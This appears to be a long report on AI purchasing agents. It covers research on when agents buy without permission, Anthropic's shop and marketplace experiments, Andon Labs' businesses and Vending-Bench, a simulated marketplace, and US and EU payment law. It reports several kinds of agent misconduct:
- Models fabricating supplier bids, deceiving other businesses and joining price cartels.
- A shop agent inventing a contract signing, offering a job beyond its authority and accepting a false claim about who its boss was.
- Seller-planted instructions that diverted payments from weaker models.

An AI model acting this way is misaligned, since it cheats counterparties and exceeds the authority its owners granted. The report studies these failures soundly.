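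Some of this may not be overreach. The researchers compared each model with the same human answers whatever the standing instruction was, so a model that had just been told not to bother checking may have been following that instruction. That is a fair defence of the models, but it doesn't help the shopper much. A person who gives a sweeping instruction may still want to be asked before a final sale a few days later, and a purchase made without asking would then be authorised but unwanted.

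### Moving the line for each person

Shimizu and colleagues tried three remedies. In the first, a separate, cheaper model read the shopper's concern and the product information before each purchase, and replaced the purchase with a question if the information was insufficient. When applied to the recorded decisions, this check stopped every purchase made on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, it produced 181 questions, compared with 657 under a policy of always asking. Relying on the buying agent's own report of the evidence caught only 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence. But the separate model's check assessed only the evidence, so it would allow the purchase of a well-described final-sale item. The researchers had also planted the gaps that it found.

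The second remedy was to learn from each person's own answers which automatic purchases they would allow. With 30 to 40 answers from one person, a simple statistical model predicted whether that person would allow other purchases with a median accuracy of 79%. This is useful but less impressive than it sounds, because in a related test, always guessing each person's more common answer was right 68% of the time. For the one annotator with enough answers to test it, what the model learned also did not carry over between clothes and hotels. A company that trained an agent on its decisions about office supplies would probably have to start again for travel.

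For the third, the researchers turned each annotator's answers into a short list of rules, such as confirming first when an item is non-returnable, and added it to the model's prompt. The share of cases in which a model bought without the annotator's permission fell for all sixteen models:

| Model | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
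| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

The models also became too cautious in some cases, and the share of permitted automatic purchases they missed rose from 15% to 36%. The researchers tested the models on the same cases they had used to fit the rules, so the table shows how well models follow a given list, not how well the list would work on new purchases.

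The human answers have limits too. The annotators were playing a role with no money at stake. Two of them were authors (removing their answers left the main results unchanged), and the rest came from the researchers' own network. Agreement between annotators was low, about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Nobody answered the same case twice, so some of what looks like personal preference may be people changing their minds. The cases were short summaries with a single decision, although a smaller test with longer product pages gave similar results on missing evidence.

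Still, a company could act on the agreement about final sales by having its purchasing system send a human every order for goods that the seller won't take back, whatever the amount. Blackburn and colleagues already do this for irreversible payments. Software outside the model could enforce the rule, as long as the seller states its returns policy in a form that the software can read.

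## Anthropic's shop and marketplace experiments: agents that had authority and used it badly

Acme's purchasing agent could pay only approved vendors, and only up to $5,000 at a time. Since 2025, several research teams have tried a looser arrangement, giving an agent some money and a goal and leaving nearly every decision to it. The agents in these experiments lost money mostly through decisions they had permission to make, and nobody stole a key or forged a mandate.

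In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment named Project Vend. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout, and its customers were Anthropic staff. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, kept the shop stocked.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* includes part of the instructions for its agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius. Its goal was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and the instructions set very few limits. Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0 (the published text has a placeholder for the starting balance), and it had to avoid orders much larger than the shop could store, which was about 30 of each product. It could search the web, keep notes, chat with customers on the office messaging service,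 change prices at the checkout and email wholesalers. The emails went only to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

Claudius lost money, most steeply on metal cubes. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal items too. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them, and offered them for less than it had paid. It also missed chances to profit. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

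Customers soon found they could get discounts by asking, and some got free items, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The agent also made mistakes unrelated to pricing. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person, at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. If a supplier had later disputed what was agreed, the agent's version of events would have been poor evidence.

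### A manager built on the same model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop did much better and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The agent could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it could collect a customer's money before ordering anything. Anthropic also instructed it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

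Anthropic considers the new checking procedure one of the most useful changes. But the company made many other changes over the same period, and its staff had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent named Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets and announced that it had to approve all financial decisions and that nothing could sell at a margin below 50%. The number of discounts then fell by about 80%, and giveaways halved. But Cash refused over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount usually costs only part of it.

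The manager was a weak check partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius, the agent it managed, and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money despite the manager. The manager could also be careless with figures. In one message it put the gap between $2,649.20 of revenue and a $15,000 target at $12,287.25, about $64 too low. A company that wants two approvals for a large payment, as Acme does, would gain little if both came from copies of one model.

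Anthropic's one firm control over spending was that a human had to make every purchase, because Claudius had no means of paying suppliers. This did not stop the agents from making promises that could cost the shop money later. When an engineer proposed fixing the price of onions for January, Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. If onions cost more by then, the shop would pay the customer the difference. A doubling of the price would have cost the shop $260, and nothing capped the loss. Cash cancelled the plan after an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

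Claudius also offered a member of staff a job as a security guard, although it had no authority to hire anyone. More worryingly, during a vote on what to name the new chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had backed one suggestion. Claudius eventually announced that a colleague named Mihir had won the job of chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to take back control. An agent that can be wrong about who its boss is may follow its limits and still accept new ones from the wrong person.

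The table separates the decisions that went beyond the agents' authority from those that only hurt the shop.

| Decision | Beyond the agent's authority? | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Offered metal cubes for less than it had paid | No | The difference on each cube sold |
| Gave discounts and free items to people who asked | No | Lost revenue |
| Did not take up $100 for drinks costing $15 | No | About $85 of profit |
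| Told customers to pay into a nonexistent account | No stated rule forbade it | Payments that might never arrive |
| Approved more refunds and store credits | No | Lost revenue |
| Agreed to fix the price of onions | No shop rule forbade it, but US law did | None, because a colleague objected |
| Offered someone a job at $10 an hour | Yes, and the wage was below California's minimum | None, because a colleague objected |
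| Announced a new chief executive | Yes | None, because staff reversed it |

The loss-making sales conflicted with the instruction to make a profit, but that instruction did not rule out any particular sale. Shops sometimes sell below cost to clear old stock or bring in customers. In Donnat's terms, profit was a direction rather than a boundary, so software could not have checked an individual price against it. The owner could have added a boundary, such as a till that blocks any price below cost, but nobody had done so in the first phase.

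Anthropic later handed the set-up to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tried to get free things out of it. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and that these purchases ruined the business.

### Larger budgets and newer models

In 2026 Andon Labs opened businesses with more at stake. It gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit from a shop in San Francisco, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Within two weeks of opening, Luna had hired staff but also placed large orders for things the shop did not need.

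An agent named Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café in Stockholm that has no stove. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

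The eggs are an example of an authorised but unwanted transaction. A café may reasonably buy eggs from a food wholesaler, and almost any café's budget would cover 120 of them, so limits on the seller, the category and the price would all have allowed the order. A barista would have refused it immediately, so approval of each purchase would have worked well here if the request had gone to somebody who knew the kitchen.

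Andon Labs did stop its agents from deciding whether workers get paid. Fortune (2026) reports that the two workers at the San Francisco shop have contracts with Andon Labs itself, with guaranteed pay, so the company still owes their wages if Luna spends the money on something else.

Simulations of newer models show a different problem. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and deals with suppliers who may try to cheat it. The main score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record in 2026, with a mean final balance of $11,182, but fabricated supplier bids along the way.

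Other releases varied a good deal. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all used deception to increase their balances. Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8, which still joined price cartels (agreements between competitors to keep prices up), but less often. It was also worse at running the business. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next model tested, Claude Fable 5, moved back towards the earlier behaviour.

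Claudius gave the shop's money away to people who asked, while some of these later models cheated other businesses to make more. An owner might prefer an agent that cheats until a supplier sues or a competition authority investigates. Andon Labs asked the models to maximise money, and a human manager would assume that this did not include fraud. The later models were tested in simulations, though, and may act differently with real suppliers.

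### Agents that bargained for Anthropic's staff

Project Vend had an agent on one side of each sale. In December 2025 Anthropic put agents on both sides, in an office marketplace for second-hand goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 employees each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell and might buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

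The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods. The employees were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic ran the same market four times at once, but only one run's results determined who actually got what. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Nobody knew which model they had.

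| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---:|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | No, narrowly |
| Price received when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | No |

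The average item sold for $20.05, so the weaker model cost its user about 12% of that price when buying and 13% when selling. The gap on a single item could be much bigger. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer both times. Anthropic warns that the price estimates may be somewhat too high if Opus agents also found better opportunities, since the experiment did not randomise which deals took place.

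No spending limit would have prevented these losses. Someone who tells an agent to pay at most $100 for a bike can't complain that it broke the limit by paying $65, even if a better negotiator would have paid $50.

Most people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals about as fair as Opus users did (4.06 against 4.05, where 4 means fair to both sides). Employees also ranked the results of all four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

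The ranking doesn't prove that people can't see the difference, because with only 28 people, a real preference of that size would usually be impossible to tell from chance. But these employees could compare four outcomes side by side, while an ordinary user would see only one and would have even less reason to suspect that another agent could have done better.

Telling an agent to bargain harder didn't clearly help either. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Buyers who asked for them did not pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style very well. One negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as its user had asked. Anthropic notes that other researchers have found larger effects from instructions, so the question is still open.

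Two purchases show how hard it is to judge a transaction without knowing its context. One agent bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3 as a present for itself, after its user, Mikaela, had told it that it could buy itself a gift for under $5. Another agent bought its user, who likes snowboarding, the same snowboard he already owned. A reviewer checking the week's deals for mistakes would probably have flagged the ping-pong balls and missed the snowboard.

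### Taking the first offer

Microsoft researchers built a larger market in simulation, with an agent for every customer and every business. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, filled it with invented Mexican restaurants and building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. The value of a purchase to the customer was

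utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a plate of flautas (fried, rolled tortillas) costs $11 on average, getting it with the requested outdoor seating is worth $22 to the customer. A customer who pays $10 for the plate is then $12 better off with the seating and $10 worse off without it.

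This makes a partly suitable purchase worthless, which is harsh for dinner but about right for shoes in the wrong width.

When the software handed each agent the three best-matching businesses, some models came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. As the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

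The agents also tended to accept whichever proposal arrived first. Across the models, the first proposal won between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third rarely did. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but in one of their own results it was only 4.5 times. When GPT-4.1 chose contractors, it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

Taking the first offer does no harm if the others are equally good, but it hurts the customer when a better one arrives a minute later. It may hurt everyone in the longer run, because businesses would gain more from replying quickly than from improving what they sell.

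Some sellers in the simulation also lied. They claimed fake awards, invented happy customers, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or planted text that looked like instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models did not, and planted instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest seller. But Sonnet 4.5 still shopped poorly in some tests, accepting the first proposal every time.

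All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The simulated market also lacked refunds, reviews and repeat visits, which give businesses in real markets a reason to treat customers well.

### Why permission led to bad purchases

Many of the failures came from things nobody had told the agent. People leave most of their wishes unstated because another person would already know them. Nobody writes "do not buy me a snowboard I already own" in a shopping instruction, and a café owner would not think to mention the missing stove. More information helps, and Claudius recovered after changes that included letting it see the cost of its stock. But the owner has to guess which facts will matter, much as the runner had to think of the width before signing a mandate.

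Anthropic suspects another cause, its practice of training models to be helpful to the person they are talking to. That person is usually the one the model is supposed to serve in an ordinary chat, but in a shop it is a customer who wants a lower price, and the owner isn't in the conversation. An agent that tries to please the customer will give away the owner's money without breaking any rule.

This explanation fits both the discounts and Cash's habit of approving most of what Claudius asked for. It remains a suspicion, because Anthropic did not test a model without that training. Some of the cubes sold at a loss simply because the agent hadn't looked up the cost. Displaying costs would fix that problem, but not a tendency to give in.

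Weak bargaining is easier to work around. Many companies require three quotes for a large purchase, and software could similarly hold back an agent's payment until three proposals had arrived. This would stop the agent from paying before it had anything to compare, though it couldn't make the agent compare the proposals properly.

None of these experiments shows how often agents make bad purchases in ordinary use. Anthropic's staff tried to trick Claudius for fun, which most customers of a real shop would not do. On the other hand, a professional fraudster would have more patience and a stronger motive. The sums were also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports a little over $14,000 in total sales from seven real vending machines, about $2,000 a machine. In Project Deal, the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues using their employer's money, and may have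 cared less about a few dollars than they would at home.

The experiments are better evidence of what can go wrong. One case, in which an agent bought 120 eggs for a café that had no stove, is enough to show that an agent can make useless purchases within its authority.

### What a model's constitution can add

The constitutions that developers write for their models might help prevent some of these failures. Unlike a spending cap, a written principle can specify whose interests an agent should serve. It could instruct a model to be polite and honest with customers while protecting the shop owner's interests, and to make money for the owner without cheating suppliers.

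General training of this kind can cover situations an owner never thought about. Claudius refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, although the published part of its shop instructions mentions neither. Anthropic does not trace those refusals to a particular passage in its constitution, but they are the sort of behaviour the constitution is meant to produce.

However, a constitution can't include the facts of a particular business, such as that a café has no stove or that a shoe shop needs a 50% margin, because the same text has to work for cafés, shoe shops and households. It can instruct the model to find out such facts before buying, but the model still has to decide which ones are worth finding out.

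The model also decides how to weigh one principle against another. Being kind to a customer conflicts with protecting the owner's money when someone asks for a free tungsten cube, and a reasonable-sounding plea may persuade the model to give it away. If the model gets it wrong, nothing in the constitution stops the sale. A till that rejected prices below cost would have stopped it, whatever the customer said. That till would not have helped with the eggs, and it would need an exception for clearing old stock and a separate limit on refunds.

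Changing the model can also change how an agent behaves, even if the owner's instructions stay the same. Anthropic uses a constitution in training its models, but Andon Labs still found deception in several releases. It found none in Opus 4.8 and a partial return to deception in Fable 5, so an owner who upgraded from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 could have ended up with a less honest agent.

A developer's constitution therefore meets only one of the two conditions for being constitutional in the sense used for payments. It is harder to change than to use, since a shop's owner cannot amend it, but it does not reliably bind every transaction. The owner can write new instructions for the agent, as the employees in Project Deal did when they asked for tougher bargaining. But prices there depended more on which model the employees got than on those instructions, and the developer decides how to train the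 model.

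## A holiday booked within budget and still wrong: who pays under US and European law

An agent can waste a large sum without breaking a spending limit. Wagman imagines a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user had authorised every payment, and the merchants delivered what the agent ordered.

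Wagman gives no prices, so suppose the flights cost $2,000 and the hotel $2,400. The agent stayed $600 under budget but booked a holiday the family can't use. Suppose too that the bookings bind the family even though software made them. Whether they do is a separate question of contract law. Whether anyone has to return the money depends on the country, the method of payment and exactly what the family asked for.

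Some of the mistakes are easier to complain about than others. If the family named a weekend and the agent booked another, it disobeyed an instruction, even if no software compared the dates. It is arguable whether a 40-minute journey counts as "near the beach", and perhaps nobody mentioned bags. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site that publishes law-firm articles, call such purchases "misauthorized" because the user delegated something and the agent was genuine, but the result fell outside what the user expected. They warn that the parties will often disagree about whether a purchase was misauthorized or the user simply regrets it.

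### Debit payments in the United States

If the agent paid by debit card, the family will probably bear the whole loss. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, cover debit cards, prepaid cards and other electronic payments from a consumer's account. Regulation E treats a payment as unauthorised if somebody other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. The agent had authority to book a hotel within the budget, so the hotel payment almost certainly wasn't unauthorised. The flight payment might have been, if the agent booked a different weekend from the one the family named.

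But an exception in the definition would probably defeat even that claim. It excludes payments by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or access code, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make payments. Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given. If the same applies to agents, the family could not recover the money from a US bank, whether the holiday cost $4,400, within the limit, or $5,600, over it. Breaking the limit can still strengthen a principal's case against other parties.

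Notifying the bank protects the family only from later payments. Suppose the agent pays for the flights on Monday, the family tells the bank on Tuesday that the agent may no longer pay, and the agent pays for the hotel on Wednesday. The family still bears the $2,000 for the flights, but the bank can't use the exception to refuse a refund of the $2,400 for the hotel. The family must notify the bank itself, so telling only the agent to stop is not enough.

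Lawyers disagree about whether an AI agent is a "person" under this exception. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an alert from the US law firm Goodwin, treats the point as largely settled. It says users are generally responsible for payments made by any person or AI they have given their credentials to. *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants contest disputed payments, calls the question open and reports finding no CFPB guidance on it in November 2026. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, also lists the Act's application to agents as a possible gap in the law.

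Goodwin probably has the better argument, because Regulation E's definition of a person includes corporations. The provider that runs the software is therefore usually a person, even if the software may not be, and the family gave its card details to the provider. If a court disagreed, the family could try to recover the cost of the flights by proving that it had named the right weekend, but it would still have little hope of recovering the cost of the hotel.

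Debit law has no procedure for purchases that turn out badly. *CFPB Issues Compliance Aid on Electronic Fund Transfers* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025) lists unauthorised or incorrect transfers and bookkeeping mistakes among the errors a bank must investigate. The payment for the flights went to the right airline for the right amount, so it was not "incorrect" in this sense.

Regulation E has special rules for payments that consumers authorise in advance. Consumers can stop such a payment before it is due, and they are entitled to notice if the amount changes. However, the rules cover only payments that recur at substantially regular intervals, such as monthly bills, so they do not apply when an agent waits for a cheap flight and then pays once.

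### Credit cards and disputes with the seller

Under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, a credit card gives the family more ways to contest a payment. The first is again to claim that the payment was unauthorised. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines unauthorised use as use by someone who had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder got no benefit.

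Apparent authority makes the claim harder to win than the wording for debit cards suggests. An airline that receives a valid payment and the travellers' correct names may reasonably infer that the agent is authorised to book any weekend. Whether that is enough to establish apparent authority depends on state law. Under the CFPB's interpretation, a cardholder is also liable when a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority given, until the cardholder notifies the card issuer.

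If the family's own agent uses their card number to book flights for the wrong weekend, they may owe the full $2,000. They would owe much less if a thief had bought the flights, because a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use is normally at most $50, and it is zero if the thief ordered online with only the card number.

The second way is to dispute what the seller delivered. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* covers charges for goods or services that the consumer did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Its examples include the wrong quantity, late delivery and delivery to the wrong place. It excludes complaints about the quality of something the consumer has accepted.

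Goodwin thinks this gives users of agents more room to back out of a purchase. It probably helps very little with the holiday, because "as agreed" refers to the contract with the seller, which the agent made.

| Problem | What the seller agreed and delivered | What would give the family a better case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weekend | Tickets for the dates the agent ordered | The airline issued tickets for other dates |
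| Hotel far from the beach | A room at the address in the listing | The listing described the hotel as beachfront |
| No checked bags | The fare in the counteroffer | The airline's agent described the fare as including bags |

The rule also recognises acceptance by the consumer's "designee", so an airline could argue that the agent accepted the tickets on the family's behalf, although this would again depend on state law.

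Goodwin expects some users to describe a choice they dislike as a failure of delivery. The card issuer must investigate such a claim within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days, and the family can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. But the issuer may have little evidence to work with. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

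If the issuer sides with the family, it often passes the loss on. *The Next AI Frontier*, by another US law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that an issuer that reimburses a cardholder can recover the money from the merchant's bank, and ultimately from the merchant, through a chargeback. The airline would then pay for a mistake made by somebody else's agent. Better records of the family's instructions might not protect the airline, since they could show that the agent did book the wrong weekend.

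The third way is to raise a claim against the seller with the card issuer. The cardholder must first try to resolve the problem with the seller. The purchase must generally exceed $50 and have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home, and state law determines where an online purchase takes place. The claim can't exceed what the cardholder still owes for the purchase when they complain, so if the family has paid off all but $500 of the flights by then, it can claim at most $500.

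This right depends on having a valid claim against the seller. The missing bags may be the family's best basis for one. The family may have a claim if the airline's agent misdescribed the fare, but probably doesn't if the terms were accurate and the family's own agent accepted them.

The deadlines can also pass before the trip, because people often book holidays months ahead. Suppose the agent books in January for July, and the first card statement showing the payment goes out on 3 February. The family has 60 days, until 4 April, to report a billing error. If they discover where the hotel is only when they arrive, they have missed the deadline and probably paid the card bill too. Card network rules may allow longer, but the complaint still has to fit one of their categories.

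### Company payments

Suppose a company's agent had booked the same trip for the sales team and paid by bank transfer. Most such payments are governed by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted in substantially the same form. Under the Article, a payment order binds the company if whoever sent it had authority under the law of agency.

An order sent without authority can bind the company too. Goodwin explains that a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure in advance. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer. Under Article 4A, the customer can escape this result by proving that the order came from neither a person it had entrusted with payments nor someone who gained access through a source it controlled. A company that gave its own agent the credentials would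 struggle to prove this.

A security procedure might check a cryptographic key, the payee's account and a spending cap, but it wouldn't normally compare the travel dates with the sales team's calendar. Even if it did, Article 4A is about whether the bank should have sent the money, and gives the company no separate right to a refund for a poor purchase.

Company credit cards offer somewhat more protection, but less than a family gets. The $50 limit on unauthorised use covers organisations as well as individuals, but an issuer that supplies at least ten cards for a company's employees can agree different terms with the company. The right to raise a claim against the seller with the issuer applies only to consumer credit. A company therefore depends more on its contracts. A large company may be able to negotiate with the agent's provider over who pays for a bad booking, while a family usually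 must accept the provider's standard terms.

### What Visa and Mastercard require of providers

Card networks have begun to set rules for the companies that supply payment agents. According to Chargeflow, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 require the provider to verify the user's identity and obtain consent before storing a card or acting on a payment instruction. Each instruction must have an expiry date, and the agent may use only criteria the cardholder has defined. Goodwin says providers must also register with Visa, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction.

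Mastercard asks for clear user intent, secure credentials and an agent that others can verify. Chargeflow reports that the page setting out these requirements does not cover liability or disputes. Mastercard is also testing a score in the United States that estimates how likely it is that an agent started a payment. The score could help a bank recognise an agent's purchase, but not judge whether the purchase was right.

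Visa's rules also require order confirmations to remain available for at least 120 days. For a holiday booked on 10 January, that period ends on 10 May, two months before the family leaves. A provider that kept the confirmation only for the minimum period could have deleted it by the time the family discovers the problem with the hotel. Saving a copy when the agent books avoids this risk.

A Visa rule makes the cardholder responsible for any actions by the provider of a payment agent. Chargeflow takes this to mean that Visa treats the agent's purchase as the cardholder's own. Visa's rules create no new dispute procedures for agents, so the existing ones for cards still apply.

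This rule makes it harder for the family to pass the loss to the bank or the airline, but it doesn't settle a claim against the provider. A network's rules are part of its arrangements with banks, merchants and providers, while the family's claim would rest on a different contract or on the provider's duties as the company behind the agent. Goodwin thinks following the network's rules will probably protect a company from the network's fines, but won't prevent users from suing it for breach of contract or for exceeding their instructions.

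A provider could follow all the rules and still book the wrong holiday. Its records might show that it verified the user, enforced the $5,000 budget and sent the confirmation on time. If they also show that the family asked for a different weekend, those records would be the family's best evidence.

### The family's claim against the provider

No US payment statute decides this claim. Goodwin expects courts to apply general legal principles case by case, looking at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Its example is a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that the instructions implied a usable ticket.

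The family could make a similar argument about the hotel if it had asked for a beach holiday. It wouldn't need an implied condition for the flights if it had named the weekend. It could also argue that a sensible agent asks before spending $2,000 on a non-refundable booking. Shimizu and colleagues found that nearly everyone wanted to confirm a final sale first, which is some evidence that users expect this.

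The provider could reply that the family set a budget and did not exclude non-refundable fares, which are often the cheapest. An agent that asked about each one might lose the fare while it waited, and Goodwin notes that requiring users to review the terms before every purchase would make the product less attractive. The provider's terms of use may also limit what it owes. Even a strong claim may not be worth pursuing for $2,000, particularly if the provider holds most of the evidence.

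Regulators have not settled the matter either. Chargeflow reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said at an event in September 2026 that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents. He also warned companies against using agents to shield themselves from blame.

Wagman writes that no rule determines whether the user, the provider, the merchant or another company bears the loss. The provider's liability is indeed unsettled, but US law is fairly clear that a bank doesn't have to pay for an authorised purchase merely because the agent chose badly.

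### Europe: approving an amount and a payee

Now suppose the family lives in France, with a budget of €5,000 and flights that cost €2,000. The payments are governed by the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which each country has written into national law. The UK has kept similar rules since leaving the EU.

Most online payments need strong customer authentication, which means at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* notes that the payer must also know the amount and the payee. More detailed rules tie the authentication code to that amount and payee, so a code for €2,000 to the airline can't be used to pay €2,100 or to pay another company.

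These rules suit a product like ChatGPT Wallet, where the user approves each purchase, but they might not have prevented the bad booking. The bank's screen would show €2,000 and the airline's name, both as the family expects. The law doesn't require the screen to show the dates, the hotel's distance from the beach or the missing bags.

Agents that buy on their own fit these rules less easily. Solicitors Journal suggests that a user could authenticate once, when setting up the agent, and let it pay with a token afterwards, provided this satisfies the rules in substance. An exemption also covers payees the customer has put on a trusted list. This could work for the supermarket where the family shops every week, but not for a hotel the agent has yet to find. Sellers can sometimes charge a stored card without fresh authentication, but only under an earlier agreement with the customer.

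PSD2 allows consent in advance. A payer can consent to one payment or a series, in the form agreed with the bank, and can withdraw consent to future payments. Regulation 67 of the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 has the same structure. According to Chargeflow's guide, the unsettled question is whether a particular purchase by an agent falls within the customer's consent.

If an agent overspends, European law may help a family more than US debit law would. A payment outside the payer's consent is unauthorised, and the bank usually has to refund it unless the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The family might still lose, because the bank could argue that giving an agent free use of a card was grossly negligent. If the holiday was within budget, the bank would reply that the family had consented to the payment.

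A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of PSD2 and apply directly in every EU country. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. A long transition follows formal adoption, so the national laws based on PSD2 still govern payments in November 2026.

### Refunds for an amount nobody expected

European law sometimes gives payers a refund even for a payment they authorised. Article 76 of PSD2 applies to payments that the payee starts, or that the payer makes through the payee, as with a card. It sets two conditions:

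1. The payer's authorisation did not specify the exact amount.
2. The amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected, given their previous spending, the contract with the bank and the circumstances.

The payer has eight weeks to ask for a refund, and the bank then has ten business days to pay it or explain its refusal. For example, if the family gives a car hire company its card for a rental of about €250 plus extras, and the company later takes €900, the family may be able to get the money back.

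It is less clear how the first condition applies to an agent. The family authorised anything up to €5,000, which is not an exact amount. But the agent then ordered flights for exactly €2,000, and a bank could argue that this order was the authorisation. The law was written for people, and either reading seems possible.

The second condition is the bigger obstacle in the holiday case. Paying €2,000 for flights is not surprising within a €5,000 budget, and flights for the right weekend might have cost the same. A high budget makes it harder to argue that any amount below it was unexpected.

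Still, the right can cover some purchases within a spending cap. Suppose an agent usually spends €150 a week on the family's groceries, with a cap of €1,000 in case of a party. One week it spends €600 for no apparent reason. That is within the cap but four times the usual amount, and the law takes previous spending into account. The family could argue that the right applies, though the bank could point to the cap the family chose.

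The right covers surprising amounts and not poor choices for practical reasons. A bank can compare €600 with earlier grocery bills in its own records. To judge the flights, it would need to know which weekend the children were on holiday and what the family had told the agent. The seller would also normally fund the refund. A hire company that takes €900 can prevent the surprise by agreeing the price first, but an airline can't know that a stranger's agent has chosen the wrong weekend.

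The law could still make somebody other than the seller pay, and some proposals would put more of the loss on the agent's provider. UK law already makes banks reimburse most people tricked by fraudsters into authorising a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, under a scheme that began in October 2024. But the scheme doesn't cover ordinary disputes with genuine sellers, so it would not help a customer whose agent bought a real ticket for the wrong dates.

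### Direct debits and preset caps

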